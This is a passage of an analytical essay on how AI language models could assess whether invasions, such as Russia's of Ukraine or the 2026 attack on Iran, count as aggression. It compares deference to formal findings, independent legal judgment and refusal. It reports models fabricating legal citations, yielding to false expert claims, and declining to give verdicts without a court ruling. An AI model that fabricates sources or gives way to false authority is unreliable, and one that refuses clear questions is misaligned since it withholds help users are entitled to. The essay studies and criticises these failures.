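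His critics answer that some threats to freedom are serious enough to justify lethal force. Rodin himself allows people to kill to avoid enslavement, and losing self-government to an invader can be bad enough to justify killing too. An invader who will shoot anyone who resists already threatens lives. These replies are strong, and few people who ask a chatbot about Ukraine will doubt that Ukraine may defend itself. But Rodin's argument still shows that the legality of an act doesn't settle whether it is right or wrong. It also doesn't excuse Veldia, because an unjustified defence would not make the invasion just.

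### Kosovo

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its forces from attacking ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, then a Yugoslav province. The Security Council had not authorised the bombing, and Russia and China would have vetoed any authorisation. After 78 days Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw its forces from Kosovo.

An independent commission set up by the Swedish government concluded in 2000 that NATO's intervention in Kosovo was "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the UN Security Council had not approved it. The commission considered it justified because governments had tried every diplomatic option and because it freed most of Kosovo's people from a long period of oppression.

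NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia is the standard example of legal and moral judgments differing. The Independent International Commission on Kosovo called it "illegal but legitimate", but the commission was not a UN body, and neither judgment is a formal finding. Two days after the bombing began, the Security Council rejected a Russian-backed draft demanding that it stop, by 12 votes to 3, but that vote did not amount to a finding that the bombing was lawful. Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members at the International Court of Justice, which dismissed the cases without deciding whether the bombing was legal.

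Walzer thinks NATO's intervention in Kosovo fits the UN's definition of aggression but was still a just war, because Yugoslavia's government was the greatest threat to the Kosovars' lives. He concedes that no mass murder was in progress when NATO attacked. His case depends on what the same leaders had recently done in Bosnia, which made it reasonable to expect worse.

The violence did get worse, but most of the killings and expulsions took place after the bombing had started. The commission thought NATO had created conditions that made them easier to carry out, but had not provoked them. NATO's bombs also killed several hundred civilians. Someone could therefore accept that the bombing was illegal, agree that an illegal war can be justified, and still think this one was not. A model should be fairly confident about the law here and present the moral question as open, with the reasons on each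 side.

### Could frustration with the law excuse the attack on Iran?

The phrase "illegal but legitimate" came back into use after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen tried to explain why many Western governments had reacted mildly to an attack that most international lawyers considered unlawful. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said classifying the events legally would have little effect. Belgium's foreign minister, Maxime Prévot, said the way the operation was conducted broke the rules, but that this "must be weighed against the principle of reality".

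Shany and Cohen, who shared the lawyers' doubts, suggested two possible explanations for the reaction. One was that an illegal war could be legitimate. Iran's government had massacred thousands of protesters in January 2026 and threatened its neighbours, so many observers no longer saw it as a legitimate member of international society.

The other idea was self-preservation, which nineteenth-century states treated as a right that could override the law. Iran had called for Israel's destruction for decades, and had backed this up with missiles, a nuclear programme and allied armed groups. The Security Council had failed to stop Iran, and most lawyers read the law as requiring Israel to wait until an attack was at least imminent.

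Shany and Cohen endorsed neither idea. They warned that one leader's moral duty may seem immoral to another, and that any state could abuse a right to self-preservation. But they thought states strong enough to act alone would keep doing so if international institutions kept failing to deal with serious threats. They wanted a "pragmatic reevaluation" of the rules and institutions.

In *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, Dannenbaum and Hamilton (2026) rejected both ideas. They accepted that states sometimes break a rule to change it, but said that a state doing this must offer a new rule that every state could use. The United States and Israel had offered none. A rule that let states attack any government implicated in crimes against humanity could be used against both countries, given credible reports about Gaza and the Caribbean. Dannenbaum and Hamilton thought the natural explanation was that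 the two governments believed the law should not apply to them.

Dannenbaum and Hamilton also argued that the war did not resemble Kosovo. Neither the United States nor Israel had described its mission as preventing atrocities, and the bombing had already killed an estimated 1,205 or more civilians. They had not asked the Security Council for authorisation, and Dannenbaum and Hamilton thought a request would not have won nine votes even without a veto. The two governments also could not easily claim to have exhausted peaceful options, because the United States had withdrawn from an agreement meant to limit Iran's nuclear programme.

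Dannenbaum and Hamilton's argument is convincing on whether the attack could have changed the law, but it is less complete as a moral argument, because a government can do the right thing without asking permission or proposing a general rule. Walzer counts India's invasion of East Pakistan and Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia as humanitarian interventions because the invaders mainly aimed to stop the killing, whatever else they wanted.

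The moral case against the attack on Iran therefore also depends on the facts. Walzer's 1967 test is more permissive than the law, and Iran's hostility to Israel would meet the first part of the test. The other parts are much harder to meet, especially the last, because there was no public evidence that waiting would have made Israel's position drastically worse.

Two later replies took different sides. Just Security's *Self-Preservation and the Erosion of International Law* argues that the Charter's rules exist to protect the survival of states, so survival can't also justify ignoring them. It points out that Putin claimed in 2022 that Ukraine's possible membership of NATO threatened Russia's existence. Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury* is more sympathetic to the attackers and, like the State Department, treats the war as part of a conflict that had never ended. But it concedes that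 the American government has weakened its own case with unclear and changing aims. It also quotes the law professor Julian Ku, who complains that the law on force has "ossified into a formal binary" of lawful and unlawful.

Ku's complaint is much like Walzer's about the word "aggression". Even without a change in the law, a model can address it by saying that an attack was illegal and then explaining how serious it was and what might count in its favour.

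Shany and Cohen were almost as doubtful as their first critics that the attack met the existing legal test, so the disagreement was mainly about other questions. It would have been much the same if the International Court of Justice had ruled against the United States and Israel.

### NATO and the invasion of Ukraine

After the attack on Iran, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said that the United States and Israel had acted outside international law but that Iran bore "primary responsibility for this situation". Just Security has described such statements as alarming. But his two claims are consistent if "responsibility" means having caused the crisis.

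The political scientist John Mearsheimer has made a similar argument about Ukraine since 2014, when he published the essay "Why the Ukraine Crisis Is the West's Fault". NATO declared in 2008 that Ukraine and Georgia would become members. Mearsheimer argues that Russia saw this as a grave threat, as any great power would if a rival alliance reached its border, and that NATO's enlargement was therefore the main cause of the conflict.

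Russia's demand in December 2021 for a guarantee that Ukraine would never join NATO supports Mearsheimer's argument that the alliance's expansion provoked the invasion. But Ukraine had no date for joining, and Putin's essay on Russian and Ukrainian unity suggests he had reasons for invading besides security. Finland joined NATO in 2023, roughly doubling the alliance's land border with Russia, and Russia did not invade it. Mearsheimer's defenders can reply that Ukraine matters far more to Russia than Finland does, and that the Russian army was already fighting in Ukraine by then.

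No formal finding settles whether Mearsheimer is right about the cause. Even if he is, Russia could still be to blame, because "provocations are not the same as threats", as Walzer puts it. Walzer holds that whoever starts the violence must always justify it, though earlier events can sometimes provide the justification. Under his test, Russia would have needed evidence that NATO was preparing to attack it, and there was none. Mearsheimer himself wrote in 2022 that Putin had started the war and was responsible for how Russia was fighting it. The word "fault" in his earlier title makes a claim about causes sound like a moral verdict.

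Western leaders may still deserve some blame. If they knew that NATO enlargement was likely to lead to war and had a better option, they were reckless. This need not make Russia any less guilty, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided. A landlord who ignores warnings about an arsonist is at fault, but the arsonist is no less guilty. The argument that great powers can't avoid reacting to their rivals doesn't help Russia's case either, because it would also excuse the United States for enlarging NATO.

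### Who started the war in Georgia?

In August 2008 Russia and Georgia fought a five-day war that began in South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia where Russia had peacekeepers. The European Union asked the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini to investigate, and her mission's report of September 2009 gave different answers to questions that people often treat as one:

| Question | The mission's answer |
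|---|---|
| Who began the open hostilities? | Georgia, by shelling the South Ossetian capital, Tskhinvali, on the night of 7–8 August |
| Was that lawful? | No |
| Was Russia's response lawful? | At first, in so far as it was defending its peacekeepers, but not when its forces pushed far into the rest of Georgia |
| Who was responsible for the conflict as a whole? | No single side |

The mission gave the last answer because the shelling followed years of tension and provocation. Russia had armed and trained the separatists, much as Tormark armed the Veldian rebels, and had given Russian citizenship to many people in the region. Many headlines nevertheless reported only that Georgia had started the war, which was accurate but could easily have led readers to conclude that Russia was blameless.

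The legal answers are also open to challenge, and some lawyers criticised the mission for applying the ban on force between states to Georgia's attack on a region within its own borders. The report is not a formal finding either, because the EU is not a UN body. Georgia sued Russia at the International Court of Justice under a convention on racial discrimination, but the Court ruled in 2011 that it had no jurisdiction. A model could still rely on the mission's work as careful evidence if it gave all four answers to anyone who asked who was to blame.

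### From illegality to blame

A final judgment settles whether an invasion was illegal, and often which army moved first, but it is only evidence about who is to blame. A model should therefore express less confidence about blame than about illegality.

Suppose a model is 95 percent sure that a court was right to call an invasion illegal, and thinks that 85 percent of illegal invasions of that kind are also morally wrong. Suppose it would still blame the invader in 30 percent of cases if the court was mistaken about the law. Its confidence that the invader is to blame should then be:

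(0.95 × 0.85) + (0.05 × 0.30) ≈ 0.82

These numbers are invented, and the 85 percent should vary a great deal with the kind of war. It should be close to 100 for a war of conquest, since hardly anyone defends conquest and the moral verdict is almost as certain as the legal one, but far lower for a war to stop a massacre. A presumption that findings are legally correct can therefore support a weaker presumption of blame, which the model should drop if there is good evidence that the attacker was rescuing people.

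A finding about who started a war does very little to settle who is to blame for continuing it. Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. By the summer of 1982 Iran had recovered most of its territory, and Saddam Hussein was seeking a ceasefire. Iran's leaders refused and sent their army into Iraq, and the war lasted another six years. Iraq was the aggressor in 1980, but Iran's leaders bear much of the blame for the deaths after 1982.

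Russia's position differs from Iraq's in 1982 because Russia still occupies large parts of Ukraine. That is a good reason to hold it mainly responsible for the war's continuation. But a right to keep fighting doesn't make every decision to do so wise or morally right. Whether Ukraine or its allies ever turned down a peace they should have accepted depends on what Russia offered and whether it would have kept its word.

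## What could a model rely on instead?

Instead of deferring to formal findings, a model could judge a war for itself, follow the consensus of international lawyers, state the facts without a verdict, set out the range of positions, or decline to answer. Every option except declining still makes some use of formal findings. Independent judgment is most useful for wars that no formal body has ruled on, but it depends on how well the model knows international law. A model would handle the question "Was the invasion of Ukraine aggression?" in different ways under these five approaches.

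### Applying the law itself

A model can judge a war for itself by establishing who used force and where, comparing that conduct with the Charter and the 1974 definition, and checking whether self-defence or the Security Council's authorisation makes it lawful. If asked whether Russia committed aggression against Ukraine, it might answer, "Yes. Russia's army invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and invasion is on the General Assembly's list of acts of aggression. Russia says it acted in self-defence, but Ukraine had not attacked it."

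The model has to address the legal argument that Russia actually made. In *The 2022 Russian intervention in Ukraine*, Corten and Koutroulis use the method of the Nicaragua judgment to identify self-defence as the justification that Russia explicitly invoked. In a letter summarised in *International Institutions Mobilize to Impose Accountability on Russia*, Russia told the International Court of Justice that although Putin's speech had mentioned genocide, Russia's legal basis was self-defence under Article 51. A model that only refuted the accusation of genocide would leave Russia's main legal claim unanswered.

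It is hard to tell whether models are good enough at legal analysis for this. In *Large Language Models and International Law* (2025), Deeks and Hollis list assessing the legality of particular acts among five likely uses of language models. They did not test that use, but they did test how well ChatGPT and Meta AI could identify rules of customary law. Both models did well on settled questions. They said that customary law bans torture, and they did not accept the suggestion that it also bans the death penalty.

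The models did much worse when Deeks and Hollis asked for sources. Meta AI invented an opinion of the International Court of Justice and a General Assembly resolution, and misidentified Nicaragua v. United States as a 2001 US Supreme Court case. ChatGPT claimed that ten countries of the Global South accept that a state is responsible for armed groups it controls, but cited only a report about the rights of gay and transgender people in Africa. These models are now old, and newer ones that search for documents should make fewer such mistakes. Still, the results show that a model can describe a rule correctly and be badly wrong about who has applied it.

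Models are more likely to make errors on subjects with less text to learn from. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested three models on the data protection laws of the European Union and Saudi Arabia, the second of which is much less well documented. Accuracy was 89 to 93 percent on the European law and 29 to 46 percent on the Saudi one. The models fabricated citations in at most 8 percent of answers about the European law, but in 38 to 53 percent of answers about the Saudi one. Asking in Arabic instead of English made no consistent difference. Lawyers have written about the ban on force for eighty years, so models probably know it well. They are more likely to make mistakes about an obscure resolution or a war that few people have written about.

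*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on invented situations involving the right to water. Gemini 3 scored 58 percent, GPT-5 54 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 51 percent. All three were better at picking the applicable rule from a list (72 to 77 percent) than at recognising what kind of violation had occurred (47 to 71 percent).

Those overall scores probably make the models look worse than they are. One task was to rank legal rules by authority and relevance, and an answer counted as correct only if its order closely matched the key. The best model did this 24 percent of the time, but when human experts reviewed the ranking questions, only 63 percent of their ratings were approvals. Thais and colleagues describe the test as a pilot, and the models' developers have since released stronger ones. The test also did not cover the use of force.

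Experiments on judging are more encouraging. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, repeating an earlier experiment with 31 American federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas sympathy had some influence on the human judges. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports another experiment, in which AI models made no mistakes about which jurisdiction's law applied to a case and human judges made several.

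A judge of wars should ignore sympathy for one side. But a model that ignores a defendant's life story may still be influenced by a country's reputation, and models did judge identical conduct somewhat differently when researchers swapped the countries. Posner also doubts that a model's written reasons are what produced its decision, so a tidy legal argument about Russia doesn't prove that the model would have reached the same conclusion about France.

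### Users who claim to be experts

A model that judges for itself also has to withstand users who claim to know better. Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), in *PARROT*, asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice. The second time, they added a confident statement from a supposed expert, such as a practising attorney, that one of the wrong options was correct. They then counted how often each model chose that option:

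| Model | All subjects | International law |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.2% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4 | 80.3% | 94.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-1.5B | 94.0% | 97.5% |

*PARROT* lists international law among the subjects in which models gave way most readily to a supposed expert, with a rate of 94 percent. That rate is for GPT-4 alone, a model from 2023. GPT-5 did only slightly worse in international law than in other subjects. Its rate of 3.6 percent, or 47 answers, exaggerates the problem, because in 35 of them it had chosen the same wrong option before the expert appeared.

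Models still have this weakness, though. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that models adopted wrong answers more often, and with more confidence, when the person endorsing them claimed greater expertise. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did this too. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026), citations to legal sources misled seven models about legal claims less than citations from other fields did. DeepSeek V3.2's error rate was 7 percent with legal citations and 36 percent with the others.

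False claims of authority are probably a bigger danger to a model that defers than to one that judges for itself. Suppose a user writes, "As counsel at The Hague, I can confirm that the Court has ruled Russia's invasion lawful." A model trained to accept the Court's rulings has a special reason to believe this. It can guard against such claims by deferring only to findings it has looked up. Looking up a finding is easier than checking a vague claim about what the law is, because a real judgment has a date and a published text.

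### Questions the law leaves open

Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga argue in *When AI Should Refuse to Decide* that a legal AI system must be able to report that the law gives no determinate answer. They distinguish this from a model's own uncertainty. Reading a treaty may help a model that is unsure because it has not read it, but if the treaty supports two interpretations, more reading will not remove the choice between them. They think people should make that choice.

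They propose three kinds of output, which would apply to wars roughly as follows:

- a definite answer where the law clearly supports one, as with Russia's invasion of Ukraine;
- the competing readings where the law is open, as with a strike on a state that might attack within weeks;
- a warning that the answer may be incomplete, as with a border clash for which the model has found only one side's account.

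The warning is there because models miss relevant provisions. On 15 questions about three biodiversity treaties, the best of four models found only 53 percent of the relevant provisions, although 77 percent of the provisions it retrieved were relevant.

Their method would need changes to work for wars. It finds open questions by recording who owes which duty to whom under each treaty and looking for conflicts. The law on force rests mainly on one treaty, and its open questions usually come from vague terms such as "armed attack", so a model would need some other sign that a question is open.

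A model could ask whether a legal disagreement would remain if everyone accepted the same facts. This is a better test than whether each side has a legal argument, because every government that starts a war has lawyers who can supply one. Lawyers who agree on what an enemy was preparing may still disagree about whether a state had to wait for the attack. Russia's claim of self-defence fails this test because it depends on an attack on Russia, or something close to one, and neither happened.

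### Following international lawyers

A model that relies on international lawyers' opinions might answer, "Yes, according to nearly all the lawyers who have commented publicly. The Institute of International Law called it aggression within a week, though Russia's main lawyers' association backed the operation."

Lawyers can act faster than UN bodies, and no government can veto what they write. The Institute of International Law (2022), a society of leading scholars and practitioners, denounced "the aggression for which the Russian Federation is responsible" on 1 March, a day before the General Assembly voted. Just Security's *Statement by Members of the International Law Association Committee* on the use of force shows that specialists agreed. The Global Network of Societies for International Law's *Joint Statement Regarding the Situation in Ukraine* (2022) condemned breaches of international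 law there. Lawyers outside the West also shared this view. Rappler reported that the Philippine Society of International Law called the invasion unlawful.

The co-chairs of the Association of Lawyers of Russia took the other side in a statement on 28 February 2022 supporting a "special operation to protect Donbass". The Ukraine Bar Association and New York State Bar Association (2022) attached a translation to their joint reply. Mark Ellis, executive director of the IBA, a worldwide federation of lawyers' organisations, told the Russian association to recant. A model can reasonably give the Russian statement little weight, since it came from an organisation in the invading country and not from a body of specialists. But the model should still mention it, because it would be false to say that all lawyers agree.

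The phrase "nearly all" is the harder problem, because nobody has counted how many international lawyers agree, and there is no regular poll of them about wars. Leiden University's *Survey on Research Methods in International Legal Scholarship*, which runs from 2023 to 2027, covers how scholars around the world do research, not which wars they consider legal. People therefore tend to judge consensus from open letters, which list only those who agree, as governments' joint statements do. The letter against the attack on Iran had over 100 signatures, but it does not show how many lawyers would have refused to sign.

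The result also depends on who may take part. Libération's *Violations of international law* (2025), an appeal about Gaza, accepted signatures only from tenured academics specialising in general international law or international criminal law. That rule excluded people who know little about the subject, but also government lawyers, retired judges and most younger scholars.

The International Association of Genocide Scholars had much looser membership rules when it resolved in August 2025 that Israel's conduct in Gaza met the legal definition of genocide. About 86 percent of those voting were in favour, but only about 28 percent of members voted, so roughly a quarter of all members voted for the resolution. Members who didn't vote may well have agreed, but a model that reported that 86 percent of genocide scholars did would be making up a fact.

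Agreement on a general rule is easier to establish than agreement on a particular war. According to Just Security, the Oxford Process, which drafts statements of international rules and invites lawyers to sign them, has sought points of consensus on subjects such as digital interference in elections. Lawyers who sign such a statement can still disagree about whether a given state broke the rule.

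Lawyers are not entirely independent of governments either. In *State-Academic Lawmaking*, Hughes and Shereshevsky (2023) describe how states that can't formally change the law promote their positions through articles by respected experts that appear to be independent scholarship. Language models could give states more reason to do this. Deeks and Hollis suspect that models' answers depend more on how much text supports a position than on who wrote it. If so, a government could try to shift the apparent consensus by publishing a lot of material online.

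A model can also overstate the agreement it finds. In Opper's *Is the recent us Israeli attack illegal according to international law?*, a poll of six models by an AI company, Perplexity's Sonar Pro wrote that expert analyses "unanimously" considered the attack on Iran illegal. Most did, but some lawyers, including the US State Department's legal adviser, have defended the attack. Naming the people or organisations who hold a view is safer than attributing it to the whole profession.

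### Stating the facts without a verdict

News agencies have long experience describing violence without seeming to take sides. Reuters and the Associated Press tell their journalists not to call particular groups or attacks "terrorist" in the agency's own voice, although they may quote someone who does. In 2022 Reuters called Russia's attack an invasion and attributed the phrase "special military operation" to Moscow. A model that copied this practice might answer, "Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and has occupied part of it since. Russia says it acted in self-defence. The UN General Assembly has called the invasion aggression."

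"Invasion" describes an army entering another country, which a reporter can see, while "aggression" adds that the entry broke the law. An agency can therefore use "invasion" in its own voice and attribute "aggression" to the Assembly. Even so, "invasion" can be politically awkward. When Putin ordered troops into Donetsk and Luhansk on 21 February 2022, American officials hesitated to use the word, partly because they had threatened heavy sanctions if Russia invaded. The next day, President Biden called it the beginning of an invasion.

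Choosing the facts also involves judgment. An account of the war with Iran that begins with the bombing of 28 February 2026 leaves a different impression from one that begins with Iran's missile attacks on Israel in 2024. Both accounts could be entirely accurate. A model can reduce this problem by including the earlier events that each side cites, but it still has to decide which are relevant.

Wikipedia's editors face the same difficulty. Their neutrality policy requires articles to represent all the significant views in reliable sources fairly and in proportion. Editors should not state seriously contested claims as facts or present facts as mere opinions. In 2025 the opening of the article "Gaza genocide" stated in Wikipedia's own voice that Israel was committing genocide. Administrators locked the page because editors kept reversing one another's edits.

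In November 2025 Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, wrote on the article's discussion page that the article fell short of the site's standards. He suggested opening it with a statement that governments, non-governmental organisations and legal bodies had described Israel's actions as genocide or rejected that description. Other editors objected that this would give governments' denials the same weight as the work of scholars and human rights investigators, when the policy is to follow the best sources.

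Both sides could cite the policy because it does not specify whose disagreement makes a claim "seriously contested". A final judgment by the International Court of Justice in South Africa's case would give editors a much better reason to choose one wording over the other, though it would not end the argument. A model that states only uncontested facts also needs a tie-breaker for deciding which claims count as contested.

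For Ukraine, the factual answer is almost the same as the weakest form of deference. Its main failing is that it may not answer the question. Someone who asks whether the invasion was aggression already knows there was an invasion. If the law is clear, leaving the user to work out the verdict is unhelpful, and some users will take the missing verdict as a sign of real doubt.

### Setting out the range of positions

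A model could instead answer, "Most governments that have taken a position say yes, and so do most of the international lawyers who have commented. Russia and a few allies say no. Others, including China and India, abstained when the General Assembly voted in 2022. Some scholars accept that the invasion was illegal but blame NATO's expansion for it." This gives the user more information about the argument than a verdict alone, and it suits questions of moral blame, on which reasonable people differ.

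Researchers call the general aim pluralistic alignment. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three versions of it. An "Overton pluralistic" model presents all the reasonable answers together. A "steerable" model can answer from whichever perspective the user or developer selects. A "distributional" model gives each answer as often as people in some population would give it.

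Only the Overton version looks suitable for a question about aggression. A steerable model could tell Russian users that Ukraine was to blame and Ukrainian users the opposite. A distributional model would be even stranger. If 70 percent of the chosen population thought the invasion was aggression, about three in ten users would be told that it was not, without knowing that others had received a different answer.

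The Overton version depends on what counts as "reasonable". If every position that a government takes counts, the answer presents Russia's denial alongside the Assembly's vote and suffers from false balance. Coverage of climate change is the standard example, because scientists were far less divided than the coverage suggested. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) found that just over half of a sample of American newspaper articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to global warming and the view that natural changes alone explained it.

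*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher et al., 2025) argues that no model can be completely neutral, because its training data, design and users all introduce bias. The paper borrows from Joseph Raz, the philosopher of authority, the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and suggests eight ways to come closer to it. These include presenting several reasonable views and being open about the bias in an answer. A model could do both by setting out Russia's argument and adding that it finds the argument weak.

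A model should also apply the same standards to each act, even if one country then receives more criticism than another. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) argues that treating all countries as identical is unrealistic, since some behave more selfishly than others. It measures bias as the distance between a model's portrayal of a country and the country's actual characteristics. These differences between countries are a good reason not to balance each criticism of Russia with one of Ukraine. But a country's record is a poor basis for judging a new attack, because a country with a bad record can still be the victim.

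A model can avoid the crudest false balance by giving each position space in proportion to its support, but it then needs a way to measure support. The Assembly's votes are the easiest measure to find, but politics also influences them. A careful model would use the votes to show how widely governments hold a view and the legal arguments to judge how sound it is.

### Declining to answer

The shortest alternative is a reply such as, "I don't take positions on whether countries have committed aggression. The UN's website has the resolutions on Ukraine." A developer might prefer this because no government can complain that the model took the other side, and because a wrong verdict during a war could do harm. In 2024, Google similarly had Gemini decline questions about elections and direct users to its search engine.

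Declining makes most sense when a model lacks the facts. In Opper's poll, Grok 4.1 Fast took "the recent us Israeli attack" to mean events such as Israel's strikes on Iran in October 2024, rather than the 2026 attack. Such a model should search for recent news or ask which attack the user means, and otherwise admit that it can't tell.

Five of the six models in that poll answered "maybe". One reason, which several of them pointed out, was that the question did not name the country attacked. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote that it could not answer yes or no without a definitive ruling from a body such as the International Court of Justice, and Claude Opus 4.6 made a similar point. The poll recorded one answer per model, so it shows only that current models sometimes reason this way. This reasoning has the same effect as binding deference, because the model gives no verdict without a ruling.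 It could therefore keep answering "maybe" indefinitely about an attack that the Court will probably never be able to judge.

Refusal is even-handed only if it covers every country. A consistent model would also have to refuse to say whether Germany committed aggression against Poland in 1939, which almost nobody would want. If the developer allows an answer about Poland because the case is clear, it needs a way to recognise clear cases, and the Nuremberg judgment is an obvious source. If the developer makes exceptions case by case, the refusals will tend to protect whichever government the developer least wants to offend, much as Alice's silence about Ukraine suits the Russian government.

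### What the alternatives take from formal findings

The alternatives differ less from deference than they first appear to, because four of them have a use for findings:

| Approach | What a formal finding contributes | What remains if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Applying the law | Precedents, and a check on the model's own verdict | The Charter and the facts |
| Following lawyers | Rulings that the lawyers themselves rely on | Articles, statements and open letters |
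| Stating facts | One more fact to report | Events and each side's claims |
| Setting out positions | A guide to which positions deserve most space | Support among governments and experts |
| Declining | At most, a document to refer the user to | Nothing |

When a lawyer and a model both rely on the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment, it is easy to count the same evidence twice. The Institute of International Law's declaration on Ukraine is more useful as confirmation, because its members wrote it before the UN General Assembly voted and could not have been following the result.

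### A rule that combines them

A developer does not have to choose only one approach. The model could apply the law itself, treat any formal finding as evidence, and describe that finding precisely enough for the user to judge its weight. The description would need five details: the body, the kind of finding, the date, the vote and the main dissent. An answer about Ukraine might then be:

"Yes. Russia invaded Ukraine without a good claim of self-defence. On 2 March 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, for a non-binding resolution that deplored the invasion as aggression. Russia voted against the resolution and says it was defending itself. No international court has ruled on whether the invasion was legal."

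The first three details keep the user from mistaking the resolution for a Security Council decision, a court judgment or a measure of governments' views today. The vote and the dissent show who disagreed and why, but the model should also say whether the dissenting argument has merit, or it will reintroduce false balance.

The same rule works for a court. A model asked about Uganda's intervention in Congo could cite the International Court of Justice's final judgment of 19 December 2005, which found that Uganda had violated the ban on the use of force. It could also report the sixteen-to-one vote and the dissent by the judge Uganda had appointed. If it also called the intervention aggression, it would have to present that as its own conclusion. Where no body has ruled, it would give its own assessment and explain why there is no finding.

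The rule gives a model more details to get wrong. If a model recalls each of the five details correctly 98 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right about 90 percent of the time. At 90 percent per detail, that falls to 59 percent. The model should therefore look up the resolution or judgment rather than rely on memory. If it can't, it should leave out the tally and tell the user that it has not checked the source.
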